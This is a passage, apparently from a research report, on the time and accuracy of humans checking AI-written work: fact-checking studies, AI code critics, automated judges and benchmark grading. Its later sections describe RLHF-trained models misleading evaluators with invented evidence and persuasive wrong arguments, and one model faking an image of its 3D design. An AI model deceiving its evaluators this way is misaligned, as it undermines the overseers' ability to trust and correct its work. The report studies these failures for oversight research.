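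Developers comparing two models can avoid much of the work by checking samples, but someone who has to rely on one particular document needs to check it in full. Researchers are often unwilling to do even the smaller job. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long summaries and found that 73% included no human evaluation of the summaries. Researchers mentioned in twenty papers that such evaluation was expensive, difficult or slow.

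### How length affects people who check only a part

Length can also change the verdict of an evaluator who checks only as much as time allows. Suppose she can check 20 sentences in an hour and never makes a mistake about a sentence that she checks. One model writes reports of 20 sentences with one false sentence each. She finds it every time. Another model makes errors at exactly the same rate but writes five times as much, so its reports have 100 sentences, of which five are false. In an hour she checks a random fifth of the report, and the chance that she misses all five errors is

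(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32.

If she approves every report in which she finds nothing wrong, her false positive rate rises from zero to 32%. The second model's sentences are no better than the first's. It does better only because it writes more than she can check.

The length itself may also influence her. When a person writes a long, detailed report, the detail is some evidence of effort, and a busy reader can reasonably take it into account. An AI system can add detail with very little effort, so the same habit can mislead her. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, raise a similar doubt about tests in which experts compare AI work with human work, since little is known about what keeps those experts from judging by superficial features.

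If developers use such verdicts in RLHF, training would push the model to write more, leaving evaluators even less time per sentence.

### Checking a 100-sentence report

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people used web searches to check single sentences of AI-written text. They averaged about 25 sentences an hour in one round and 13 in a later one. Checking a 100-sentence report would take one person four hours at the faster speed and nearly eight at the slower.

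That yields only moderate accuracy. In the later round, people working without AI help judged 82.7% of the sentences correctly. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of judging ten sentences in a row correctly would be 0.827¹⁰, or about 15%, and the chance of judging all 100 correctly would be about six in a billion.

The mistakes are probably not independent, since some reports are harder than others. Suppose evaluators judge 95% of the sentences correctly in the easier half of the reports and 70.4% in the harder half. Their average is still 82.7%, but they now judge all of the first ten sentences correctly in about 31% of reports. Nearly all of these are easy reports, and evaluators do this in only 3% of the hard ones.

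Someone also has to recheck the sentences that the evaluator rejects, and the original four to eight hours don't include that work. If a report has 99 true sentences and one false one, and she is right 82.7% of the time about both kinds, she will probably catch the false sentence but also reject about 17 true ones. That leaves roughly 18 sentences to recheck to find the one error.

To judge every sentence of a longer report correctly, an evaluator has to judge more sentences and be more accurate on each. If mistakes are independent, a 90% chance of judging all n sentences correctly requires an accuracy of 0.9^(1/n) on each. The accuracy curve earlier in this report gives a rough estimate of the time this would take. The table below uses two invented values for that curve, a ceiling of 100%, which is the most favourable possible, and 3 minutes for k, which sets how slowly accuracy rises.

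| Sentences in the report | Accuracy needed on each | Minutes per sentence | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.8 | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 99.0% | 11.6 | 1.9 hours |
| 100 | 99.9% | 18.5 | 31 hours |

Under these assumptions, a sound judgement of a 100-sentence report takes about 16 times as long as one of a 10-sentence report. If accuracy on each sentence were instead capped at 95%, no amount of time would be enough, because the evaluator could get every sentence right in at most 60% of 10-sentence reports and 0.6% of 100-sentence ones.

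Most readers don't need to judge every sentence correctly. A reader who cares only about a report's main conclusion could check just the sentences it depends on, if she can tell which they are. In mathematics or software, though, one faulty step can ruin the whole result, so she can safely skip very little.

### What judging has cost

Two large tests of AI systems on professional work include figures for how long people took to judge the results. The table also includes figures for human-written code from the organisation whose programmers found 14% of their own defects. In every row, the production time is the time for a person to do the work.

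| Work | Time to produce | Time for one judgement | Judges | Judging time as a share of production time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations | 6.7 hours on average | 109 minutes on average | 3 | 27% |
| Remote Labor Index: freelance projects | 28.9 hours on average (median 11.5) | 11.4 minutes on average (limit 20) | 2 or 3 | 0.7% |
| 1,000 lines of human-written code | about 9.5 hours, for the coding alone | just under 5 hours | colleagues, number not stated | about 50% |

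GDPval's 109 minutes covers only the first time an expert graded a task, and later gradings of the same task were presumably quicker. But Patwardhan and colleagues collected three outputs from each model for each of 220 tasks and had three experts grade every output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At over an hour each, the comparisons for one model took about a year of one person's working time.

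The cost of judging also determines how much an AI system helps the person using it. GPT-5 needed about four and a half minutes for a task that took a professional 404 minutes, which makes it 90 times faster. Patwardhan and colleagues then added the time for a professional to review the result and, if it was not good enough, to do the task from scratch. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the professional's own time and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. For GPT-5, w was 39%, so the total comes to 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The 90-fold advantage shrinks to 1.12. For GPT-4o, an older model whose work was good enough only 12.5% of the time, the professional would have finished sooner without it.

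At GPT-5's success rate, even the small saving would disappear if a review took more than about 153 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the reviewer always recognises good work, which is hard to reconcile with experts agreeing only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. But they also left out the time companies spend reviewing work by people, which biases the comparison somewhat against the models.

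Judging a Remote Labor Index project took only about a tenth as long, although the projects were much bigger. The main reason is that most of the AI work was bad. The best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and an evaluator could stop at the first critical flaw. For example, an evaluator could quickly reject a video that ended after eight seconds when it should have lasted eight minutes. Some kinds of work are also much faster to check than to make, since someone can watch a one-minute advertisement in a minute even if it took a week to animate.

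Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but agreement, like accuracy, can be high without careful evaluation when nearly all the work is bad. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree about 95% of the time. To catch mistaken approvals, the researchers reviewed every project that an evaluator had accepted, which was feasible because there were so few. Two researchers also judged 50 randomly chosen projects and found none that the evaluators had wrongly rejected. However, the sample contained so few acceptable projects that this result is little evidence of how often evaluators rejected good work.

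The evaluators agreed much less when the choice was close. In another part of the study, they compared two AI systems' versions of a project and could prefer either one or call them equal. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% for random answers, and took 17.4 minutes on average instead of 11.4. Some of the extra time went on opening more files. But lower agreement is to be expected as AI work approaches the professional standard and evaluators can no longer decide by spotting an obvious failure.

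### Whether the cost is rising

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues predicted that evaluations would take longer and that evaluators would agree less often. They thought more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations could make up for the lower agreement. AI systems have since improved quickly. By July 2026, the best automation rate, the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's, had risen from 2.5% to 15.8%.

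The Center for AI Safety now says the benchmark is getting more expensive to score. Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations, also says on its *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page that they are expensive and slow enough to make frequent testing difficult. But neither gives evaluation times for the newer models, and Brand and Burnham note that the number of judges in the later rounds is not public. The prediction fits what the organisers report about costs, but no published measurement has tested it.

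The most certain increase is in the work of auditing accepted projects. At an acceptance rate of 2.5%, the researchers had about 6 of 240 projects to audit. At 15.8%, they would have about 38 for a single model, if they still audit acceptances.

The higher success rate would not by itself make the average evaluation much longer. Suppose rejecting a project takes 11 minutes and accepting one takes the full 20. The average would then be 11.2 minutes at the old success rate and 12.4 at the new one. Any large increase would have to come from failed projects taking longer to reject because their flaws are harder to find. In one example from the Center, a client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring. The version by Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, was much better than earlier attempts, and only a closer look showed that the prongs holding the stone were crudely made. The newer systems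 also work with a second AI agent that criticises each draft, so many obvious mistakes are probably gone before a person sees the work.

GDPval gives a rough idea of how much longer judging could take. Its experts judged models whose work was often about as good as a professional's, and each judgement took 27% as long as the task itself. At that ratio, a Remote Labor Index project would take nearly eight hours to judge, and having three people judge each of the 240 projects would take about 5,600 hours per model, compared with about 140 hours at the original pace. That estimate is probably too high, because so many of the projects are videos, images and sound recordings that people can take in quickly. Still, judging could take several times longer even for work that people are able to judge.

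Brand and Burnham expect something similar in ordinary jobs. They think people will spend a larger share of their time checking work as AI systems do more of it.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some kinds of work, checking is instead starting to take less time and effort. The clearest case is a formal proof, which is a mathematical argument written in a language precise enough for a computer to follow. A program called a proof checker tests whether each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules, and rejects the whole proof if any step fails. Fatigue and the author's apparent confidence, which can sway a human reviewer, don't affect the result.

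Engineers can do the same for software through formal verification. They write an exact specification of what a program must do, then prove that the program always meets it. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024), a survey of code review research, reports that formal verification tools make reviews significantly more effective and suggests using them well beyond the safety-critical systems where they are traditionally used.

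When a program comes with a proof that a computer can check, its length matters much less than in an ordinary review, because a person has to read only the specification. As an invented example, suppose an AI system writes a 5,000-line program and a proof that it meets a 200-line specification. Reading the program at 200 lines an hour would take 25 hours, and the reader would probably still miss some bugs. Reading the specification takes four hours, even at a very careful 50 lines an hour. If the next version has 50,000 lines and the same specification, the reader still needs only four hours, though the computer has more work to do.

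An evaluator who relies on a proof checker still has to get the specification right. If it requires a sorting program to return a list in increasing order but doesn't require the list to contain the original items, the proof checker will accept a program that always returns an empty list. A theorem can have the same problem if one of its definitions doesn't mean what the reader thinks. The evaluator therefore has to spend her time on the statement and the definitions behind it, where a mistake can be as hard to notice as a bug.

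The bigger restriction is that someone must be able to state the requirement exactly. "This list is in order" is easy to formalise, unlike "a reasonable client would accept this floor plan". Many research reports combine both kinds of claim. A computer could check a paper's algebra and rerun its statistics, but a person would still have to read all of it to decide whether the experiment measured what the authors think it measured.

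## Tools and AI assistance for evaluators

A proof checker does part of the evaluator's job. Most tools leave the decision to her but affect the evidence she bases it on. They can help her gather evidence faster, raise the top of the accuracy curve by giving her evidence she couldn't otherwise get, or lead her to examine less evidence because she trusts the tool.

A search engine mostly speeds up checking. It finds facts that an evaluator could have looked up in a library, so it lowers k, the number that sets how slowly accuracy climbs. A program that opens 3D files can raise the ceiling on accuracy, because an evaluator who has only a picture of a building can't tell whether there is a usable 3D model behind it, however long she looks.

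An AI system that offers a verdict can raise an evaluator's accuracy without helping her verify anything. Suppose an evaluator working alone is right 75% of the time after five minutes, and the AI is right 88% of the time. If she copies the AI's verdict, she reaches 88% in a few seconds, but she catches none of its mistakes, and her employer could have had the same verdicts without her. Copying and real help can produce the same average accuracy, so the useful measure is her accuracy when the AI is wrong. If she does worse in those cases than she would have done alone, she is over-relying on it.

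### Sharing the work with an AI fact-checker

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied both the benefits of AI help and over-reliance on it. Their participants used web searches to check 1,918 single sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was the reference. The participants were online workers screened for general competence but not for fact-checking skill. In the first round, without AI help, they judged 75.1% of the sentences correctly.

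The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each one, picks out relevant quotations, explains whether they support the claim, and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded the badly formatted runs and took the most common verdict, which was right 87.7% of the time. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the AI's confidence.

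The AI was much less accurate when its confidence was low. On the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of the runs agreed, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of the human participants was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore gave people the final say on these sentences and left the other 1,638 to the AI. This raised accuracy by 10.8 points on about 15% of the sentences, and by 1.6 points overall, to 89.3%. When people also saw the evidence the AI had found, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

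This arrangement saves a lot of human work because people judge only one sentence in seven, but it also limits overall accuracy. The AI was right about 92% of the sentences it kept, which leaves about 125 errors that no person would look at. Even if people had judged all 280 of their sentences perfectly, overall accuracy would have been only 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported the results, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

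### Showing evidence or showing verdicts

In the second round, Jain and colleagues compared nine ways of presenting the AI's work against giving participants no help. Some participants saw only the search results, some also saw the selected quotations, and others saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Each person saw only one version. The results below are for the 280 low-confidence sentences. The figure marked "about 45%" does not appear in the paper's text but follows from the other two in its row.

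| What participants saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

Search results with quotations were the only kind of help that clearly raised overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, probably because a wrong verdict can still come with useful quotations. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped people more when the AI was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing a verdict with only a confidence score also led to over-reliance. A verdict alone had no clear effect.

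The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If the AI had been right on 90% of the sentences and people had responded the same way, showing them everything would have raised their average accuracy by about 12 points, compared with about 7 for the quotations alone. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would then choose the display that made people worst at catching the AI's mistakes.

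One version tested debate, a form of scalable oversight in which AI systems argue for opposite answers. Participants saw one case for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate", and judged 64.9% of the sentences correctly. This was slightly below accuracy with no help, though the difference could be due to chance. Debate did not cause over-reliance, but people may have ignored it. It had twice as much text as the next longest version, and the researchers had not trained the AI to argue both sides.

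Paying for accuracy made little difference. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they rated at least six sentences and got at least 80% right. Participants could spend nearly ten minutes on each sentence and still meet the six-sentence minimum. Without AI help, accuracy on the 280 sentences was 67.3% without the bonus and 68.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, which was only just statistically significant. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them when offered a bonus.

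This is somewhat surprising, because Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which bonuses did reduce over-reliance. In that work, people seemed to weigh the effort of reading an explanation against the benefit of being right, and to follow the AI when reading was too much trouble. Other researchers have reduced over-reliance by making people wait, or by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Both methods use up some of the time the tool might have saved.

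### Time and practice in the fact-checking study

By the third round, participants without AI help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first. They had also slowed down a great deal, but the researchers attribute the improvement to practice rather than the extra time, since many people took part more than once.

| Round | Sentences to rate | Ratings per hour | Minutes per rating | Accuracy on all sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
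|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,918 | 25.2 | 2.4 | 75.1% | 71.3% (majority vote) |
| Second | 611 | 14.2 | 4.2 | not measured | 67.3% |
| Third | 1,918 | 13.0 | 4.6 | 82.7% | 74.1% |

Results from the second and third rounds suggest that practice improved accuracy. Individual accuracy on the same 280 sentences rose by almost seven points, though people spent nearly the same time on each rating. The extra 24 seconds probably don't explain the gain. The group may also have changed, if more capable people were more likely to return.

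The large slowdown came between the first and second rounds, but it's hard to tell whether accuracy improved because the reported figures aren't directly comparable. The first round's 71.3% is the accuracy of a majority vote of about five people, while the second round's 67.3% is the average for individuals. Voting cancels out some individual mistakes. On the full set of sentences, it raised first-round accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, or to 84.7% according to the study's appendix. If it helped about as much on the 280 sentences, individuals in the first round were right 62% to 66% of the time, and the slower second-round participants were slightly more accurate. But if voting helped less on hard sentences, accuracy may not have improved at all.

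That slowdown was also partly because the second round used only the 611 sentences on which the AI was less confident, which were harder for people as well. The first-round speed is uncertain too. Jain and colleagues recruited raters for 800 hours and collected an average of 5.32 ratings per sentence, which comes to about 13 ratings an hour if they worked all those hours. Either half the hours went unused or the first round was much slower than 25 ratings an hour.

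So the study can't separate the effect of time from the effect of practice. Researchers didn't assign participants to spend two minutes or four on a sentence, and the speeds come from logged times, which have the problems described earlier. Separating the two effects would require giving newcomers and experienced evaluators the same set of time limits.

Practice also changed how much the tool helped. In the third round, the quotations no longer made a clear difference, and people who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, did worse than people with no help (70.0% compared with 74.1%). When the researchers again combined the AI's verdicts with people's majority votes on the sentences where its confidence was low, they reached 90.4% with unaided people and 90.7% with people who saw the quotations. Practice may also have contributed to the earlier 91.3%, because people who had taken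 part before could join that experiment.

### AI critics for code

A critic is an AI system that points out problems in another system's work. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early one, CriticGPT, which was trained at OpenAI from a model in the GPT-4 family. To get programs with known bugs, the researchers paid contractors to add subtle ones to code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in the programming language, then reviewed the code. They could run it and consult manuals, and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review, but CriticGPT caught many more of the added bugs.

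Fifty minutes is a long time to review these programs, most of which were short. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries involved. Some bugs were also very hard to spot. A reviewer who stops after two comments might find more bugs by continuing, but one who doesn't know how a library behaves needs to learn about it or get help from someone who does. So neither the time reading nor the ceiling reading fully explains the result.

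When contractors started from CriticGPT's comments, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did alone. But their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. Contractors often deleted its comments and less often added new ones, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms.

Another result suggests that people can recognise errors they would not find. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with its critique. In 24% of these cases, people agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor reviewed answers that had been rated flawless, without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. This comparison is biased in CriticGPT's favour, because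 the 24% covers only answers it had objected to, and some people may have agreed too readily. But if most of those objections were sound, the original contractors had missed errors that they could have confirmed quickly.

CriticGPT's false alarms were still common, and each one takes time to check. Its successor at OpenAI, which Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe, can read a whole codebase and run the code. They designed it to make fewer comments and be right more often, even if it misses some bugs. A comment is worth showing if

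P(correct) × C(saved) − C(checking) − P(incorrect) × C(false alarm)

is positive. Here C(saved) is the cost that a correct comment avoids, C(checking) is the cost of having a person verify it, and C(false alarm) is the further damage from a wrong one. To take invented numbers, suppose a real bug would cost an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes and a false alarm wastes another five. A comment with an 80% chance of being right is worth 48 − 10 − 1 = 37 minutes. With a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer would be better off not seeing it.

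An AI reviewer also has a limited amount of computation for checking. Trębacz and colleagues varied this amount and counted how many known problems in code their reviewer found. It caught a large share of the serious ones with a small fraction of the computation the AI programmer had used to write the code. More computation mostly reduced false alarms. Reducing computation lowered the reviewer's performance more on AI-written code than on human-written code, which may mean that AI-written code takes more effort to check. The test included only problems that people had already confirmed, so it can't show how many others the reviewer missed.

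Human reviewers may need more effort to check AI-written code than human-written code. In 278,790 review conversations from open-source projects, *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on the AI-written code. The two kinds of code may have differed in other ways, such as the size of the changes.

### Whether AI help saves reviewing time

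A critic that finds more bugs doesn't necessarily save time. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes an experiment in which 29 developers looked for planted defects in small programs while software logged what they did. They started from scratch on some programs, from a GPT-4 review on others, and from a review listing every planted defect on the rest. The researchers had prepared this last review but told the developers it came from an AI.

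On average, GPT-4's reviews identified 42% of the planted defects. Developers who started from these reviews reported a median of 50%, no more than those who reviewed the code from scratch. If they had also found half of the defects that GPT-4 missed, they would have reached about 70%, but they mostly kept to the lines that GPT-4 had commented on. Reviews written from scratch covered 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those that started from GPT-4's. Developers with GPT-4's help reported more problems overall, but not more of the serious ones.

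Developers who received the complete review kept nearly all of it and so reported nearly all the defects, but they didn't finish sooner. They may have spent the time confirming each comment, since they couldn't know the list was complete. The experiment was small. Today's AI reviewers are much better than GPT-4, but the result for the complete review doesn't depend on how good GPT-4 was.

AI suggestions can add to the reviewer's work. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial at Meta of a tool that writes a fix when a reviewer criticises some code. Reviewers who could see these fixes spent 5.5% longer looking at each change. Engineers said they felt they had to read and check the AI's fix before approving anything. The increase disappeared when Meta showed the fixes to the code's author but collapsed them for reviewers.

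*Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites a controlled trial with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant shortened the average review by 23%. The reviewers may have checked just as well in less time, or they may have trusted the assistant and checked less. Review time alone doesn't show which, so such a trial should also plant bugs that the assistant misses and count how many the reviewers find.

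Surveys and company records are less encouraging about total time. In *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), developers marked 73.8% of the AI's comments as resolved, but pull requests (proposed code changes) took longer to close. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that developers who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests.

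An AI reviewer can be valuable without saving time if it does checks that people would have skipped. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. Some of the AI reviewers had read the code behind the papers. One scientist admitted to not doing this regularly because it takes so long. In one case, the AI pointed to code suggesting that a supposedly wireless device had been wired during the measurements.

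The scientists then had to decide whether the AI was right about the code. One thought it probably was, but hadn't read all of the code and couldn't be sure. At least one other used Claude Code, another AI system, to check the claim. Using an AI to check may well be better than nobody reading the code, but it still relies partly on trusting the AI.

### Automated judges

An automated judge makes each decision without a person. It costs far less than a human evaluator, but its accuracy is usually known only for the kind of work its developers tested it on.

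The Center for AI Safety's judge for the Remote Labor Index is an AI agent that opens a project's files and decides whether a client would accept them. The center tuned it by adjusting a single threshold until the judge accepted about 3.3% of the projects by four earlier models, the same share that people had accepted. The judge overestimated the success rates of two newer models, GPT-5.5 by a factor of 2.9 and Claude Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3.

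With 240 projects per model, these rates imply a minimum number of mistakes by the judge. Even if it accepted every project that people accepted, it was wrong to accept the others it accepted.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Wrongly accepted, at least | False positive rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 43 | 28 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 11% |

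The judge accepted only about 3% of the earlier models' projects, so its false positive rate on them can't have been much above 3%. It therefore became at least three times as likely to accept bad work when the models improved. Its accuracy on GPT-5.5 could still have been as high as 88%, but rejecting every project would have been 94% accurate.

The judge ranked the models well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 with the human results, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. That makes it useful for deciding which of two models is better, but not for estimating how much paid work a model can do. It is only a rough guide to the size of an improvement, since people accepted five more projects from Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, while the judge accepted two more.

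The center's explanation is that judging these projects properly requires operating professional design software, which AI agents still do badly. When GPT-5.5 faked the picture of its 3D design, a judge that couldn't use the 3D software reliably had only that picture to assess, and more time to think would not have helped. The judge's software skills seem to limit its accuracy here, so improving them could make it more accurate.

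Patwardhan and colleagues had more success with an automated judge for GDPval, although they do not consider it a full substitute for experts. The judge compares an AI system's work with a professional's and gives 1 if the AI's is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Its agreement with an expert on one comparison is 1 − |H − A|, where H is the expert's score and A is the judge's, so a tie counts as half right when the expert preferred one side. Average agreement was 66% between the judge and experts, and 71% between two experts.

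The five-point gap is larger than it looks, because two people choosing among the three scores at random would agree 56% of the time. The experts exceeded that by 15 points and the judge by 10. The figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the judge could not grade reliably. Some needed internet access or a programming language other than Python, and others involved audio that the judge could not interpret.

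Like the center's judge, it did worse on strong models, agreeing less with experts about work by OpenAI's more capable ones. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the judge is built on GPT-5 and that models often favour their own answers. But two experts also agreed less with each other about work by capable models, so some of the difficulty is that the choices were closer.

Developers who use an automated judge therefore need new human verdicts whenever the models improve, or they won't know how far off the judge is. They could reduce the work by asking people to review only what the judge accepts, much as Mazeika and colleagues reviewed their human evaluators' acceptances. For GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, that would have meant reviewing 43 projects instead of 240. The result would be reliable only if the judge rarely rejects good work, and checking that would take a large sample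 of rejected projects, as it would for the human evaluators.

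## Convincing errors under a fixed time limit

Evaluators often miss an error because they run out of time or don't know enough to recognise it. RLHF may add to the problem by teaching a model to make the kinds of errors that evaluators overlook. Wen and colleagues tested this with human evaluators in 2024, and theirs is still the central experiment on convincing errors. Their models were small even for 2024, at about seven billion parameters each, and other researchers have since found serious faults in the training. But the experiment is the clearest example of why results from a single time limit are hard to interpret.

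### The experiment

Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks, with 250 questions per task. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a QuALITY question and wrote an argument for its choice. The evaluator saw the passage and the argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which take most people about 15 minutes to read. In the programming task, the evaluator had ten minutes to decide whether a Python program solved a problem, and could write tests and run the program on them.

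The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and the ten programmers were students. All had passed a trial round, after which Wen and colleagues dropped people who were careless or simply agreed with the model.

Readers and programmers both had a financial reason to try to be right. Readers earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for an incorrect one. Programmers earned $9 if they were certain and right, $1 if they were certain and wrong, and $2 if they said they were unsure. A programmer with no idea would therefore make $5 on average by claiming to be certain, compared with $2 for saying they were unsure, so the confidence ratings mean little.

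The error rate in the table below is the share of judgements that did not match the reference label. The false positive rate covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | What RLHF rewarded | Error rate before | Error rate after | False positive rate before | False positive rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | A model of people's judgements of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
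| Reading | A model of people's general preferences between chatbot answers | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs after RLHF, although the outputs were hardly more correct. Most individual evaluators did worse on the trained models. The programming result is the least statistically certain because it comes from ten people (p = 0.049).

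A drop in effort doesn't explain the change. Readers used the full three minutes for both models. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds on the trained model's programs and 540 on the initial model's, and wrote slightly more tests for the trained model's. These averages are close to the 600-second limit, so many programmers probably wanted more time. Wen and colleagues never gave anyone more, so the results don't show whether it would have helped.

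Training the models on true correctness raised the false positive rate much less than training them on a stand-in for human approval. So the extra false positives seem to come from what the training rewarded rather than from RLHF in general.

### Faults in the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* that bugs in the training may have caused much of the effect. When they repeated the study's training for the reading task, the resulting models chose the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

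The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model. Chandna and colleagues estimate that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable from the remaining text. The reward model never received the story, so its scores could depend only on how good an argument sounded. Since the model had no way to become more accurate, it could increase its reward only by becoming more persuasive.

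Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the second reading condition with a newer model and full stories. RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed near 50% in the original. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result also depended partly on the older set-up.

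They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models for the other two conditions. The programming task had similar faults. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. Even so, they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programmers.

In a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with an online version of their critique, Wen and colleagues say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. But extra time can help a rushed evaluator, not one who has no access to the story.

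The critique casts doubt on whether ordinary RLHF would produce outputs this misleading. People still misjudged these outputs under these limits, and that is the study's finding relevant to verification time.

### Rushed or misled

A rushed evaluator has too little evidence, so we expect her accuracy to fall towards 50%, the score for guessing between two answers. Accuracy can fall below 50% when an evaluator is misled, because she then has reasons to believe the wrong answer.

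In the first reading condition, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF. For 250 judgements, the standard error would be √(0.585 × 0.415/250), or about 3.1 percentage points. The actual standard error is probably larger, because Wen and colleagues drew 200 questions from those where both models were right or both were wrong, drew only 50 from the rest, and then reweighted the results. If those 50 represent half of all questions, the standard error is 3.9 points and the 95% range runs from about 51% to 66%. The evaluators probably did worse than guessing, but the range barely excludes 50%, and they did so in only one of the three conditions.

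The questions themselves may be partly responsible for the errors, but they can't explain the 15.6-point increase, because the error rate on the same questions was only 42.9% before RLHF. The question writers had looked for questions that people get wrong when they skim, and Wen and colleagues kept the most tempting wrong answer to each. A hurried reader could therefore do worse than guessing even without an argument from a model.

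Evaluators' comments suggest that the trained model was more convincing because it argued more consistently and its invented evidence looked more relevant. The initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended up defending the other, which alerted evaluators to its errors. In one case, the trained model made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing.

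This counts against the simplest version of the time reading, in which a short limit only leaves evaluators with less information. But people who have been misled may recover with more time. Suppose a persuasive argument lowers the start of the accuracy curve from 50% to 35% but leaves the ceiling at 95%. The time needed to reach 90% accuracy goes from k × ln 9 to k × ln 12, which is only 13% longer. In this case the passage contains enough to refute the argument, and the evaluator changes her mind when she finds it.

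That could well have happened in the reading task, since people who read the whole passage without a time limit get about nine in ten of these questions right. But those readers hadn't just read a persuasive argument for the wrong answer. Someone who has may look mainly for passages that support it, in which case they would be less accurate even without a time limit.

More time can't help evaluators who lack the evidence altogether. The human judgements behind the first reward model, for example, came from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). These evaluators had no time limit, according to Wen and colleagues, but they couldn't see the story. They saw only what the AI models wrote about it, with a mark on each quotation that came from the text.

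When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, people chose correctly 78% of the time. Another group, given only the question and the two options, was right 60% of the time. When two models debated, people were right 88% of the time. Khan and colleagues also tested AI judges, having each model write several arguments and using the most persuasive one. This lowered accuracy when the judge heard one side and raised it when the judge heard both.

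The 78% accuracy of Khan and colleagues' evaluators is also well above the 57% that Wen and colleagues' readers achieved before RLHF, even though those readers had the passage. The comparison is rough, because the questions and models differed and Khan and colleagues' evaluators could question the model. Still, a tool that marks genuine quotations would let evaluators spot an invented one almost immediately.

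### How many checks it takes to find an error

With programs, a simple model of searching shows how much work a subtle error can cause. Suppose each check exposes the error with probability p, independently of the other checks. The chance that n checks all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of finding it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

An evaluator needs at least ln(1 − q)/ln(1 − p) checks to find the error with probability q. Evaluators in Wen and colleagues' pilot wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program. The table shows the chance of finding the error with that many tests, and how long it would take to reach a 95% chance if each test took two minutes, which is an invented figure.

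| Chance that one test exposes the error | Found with 2.4 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
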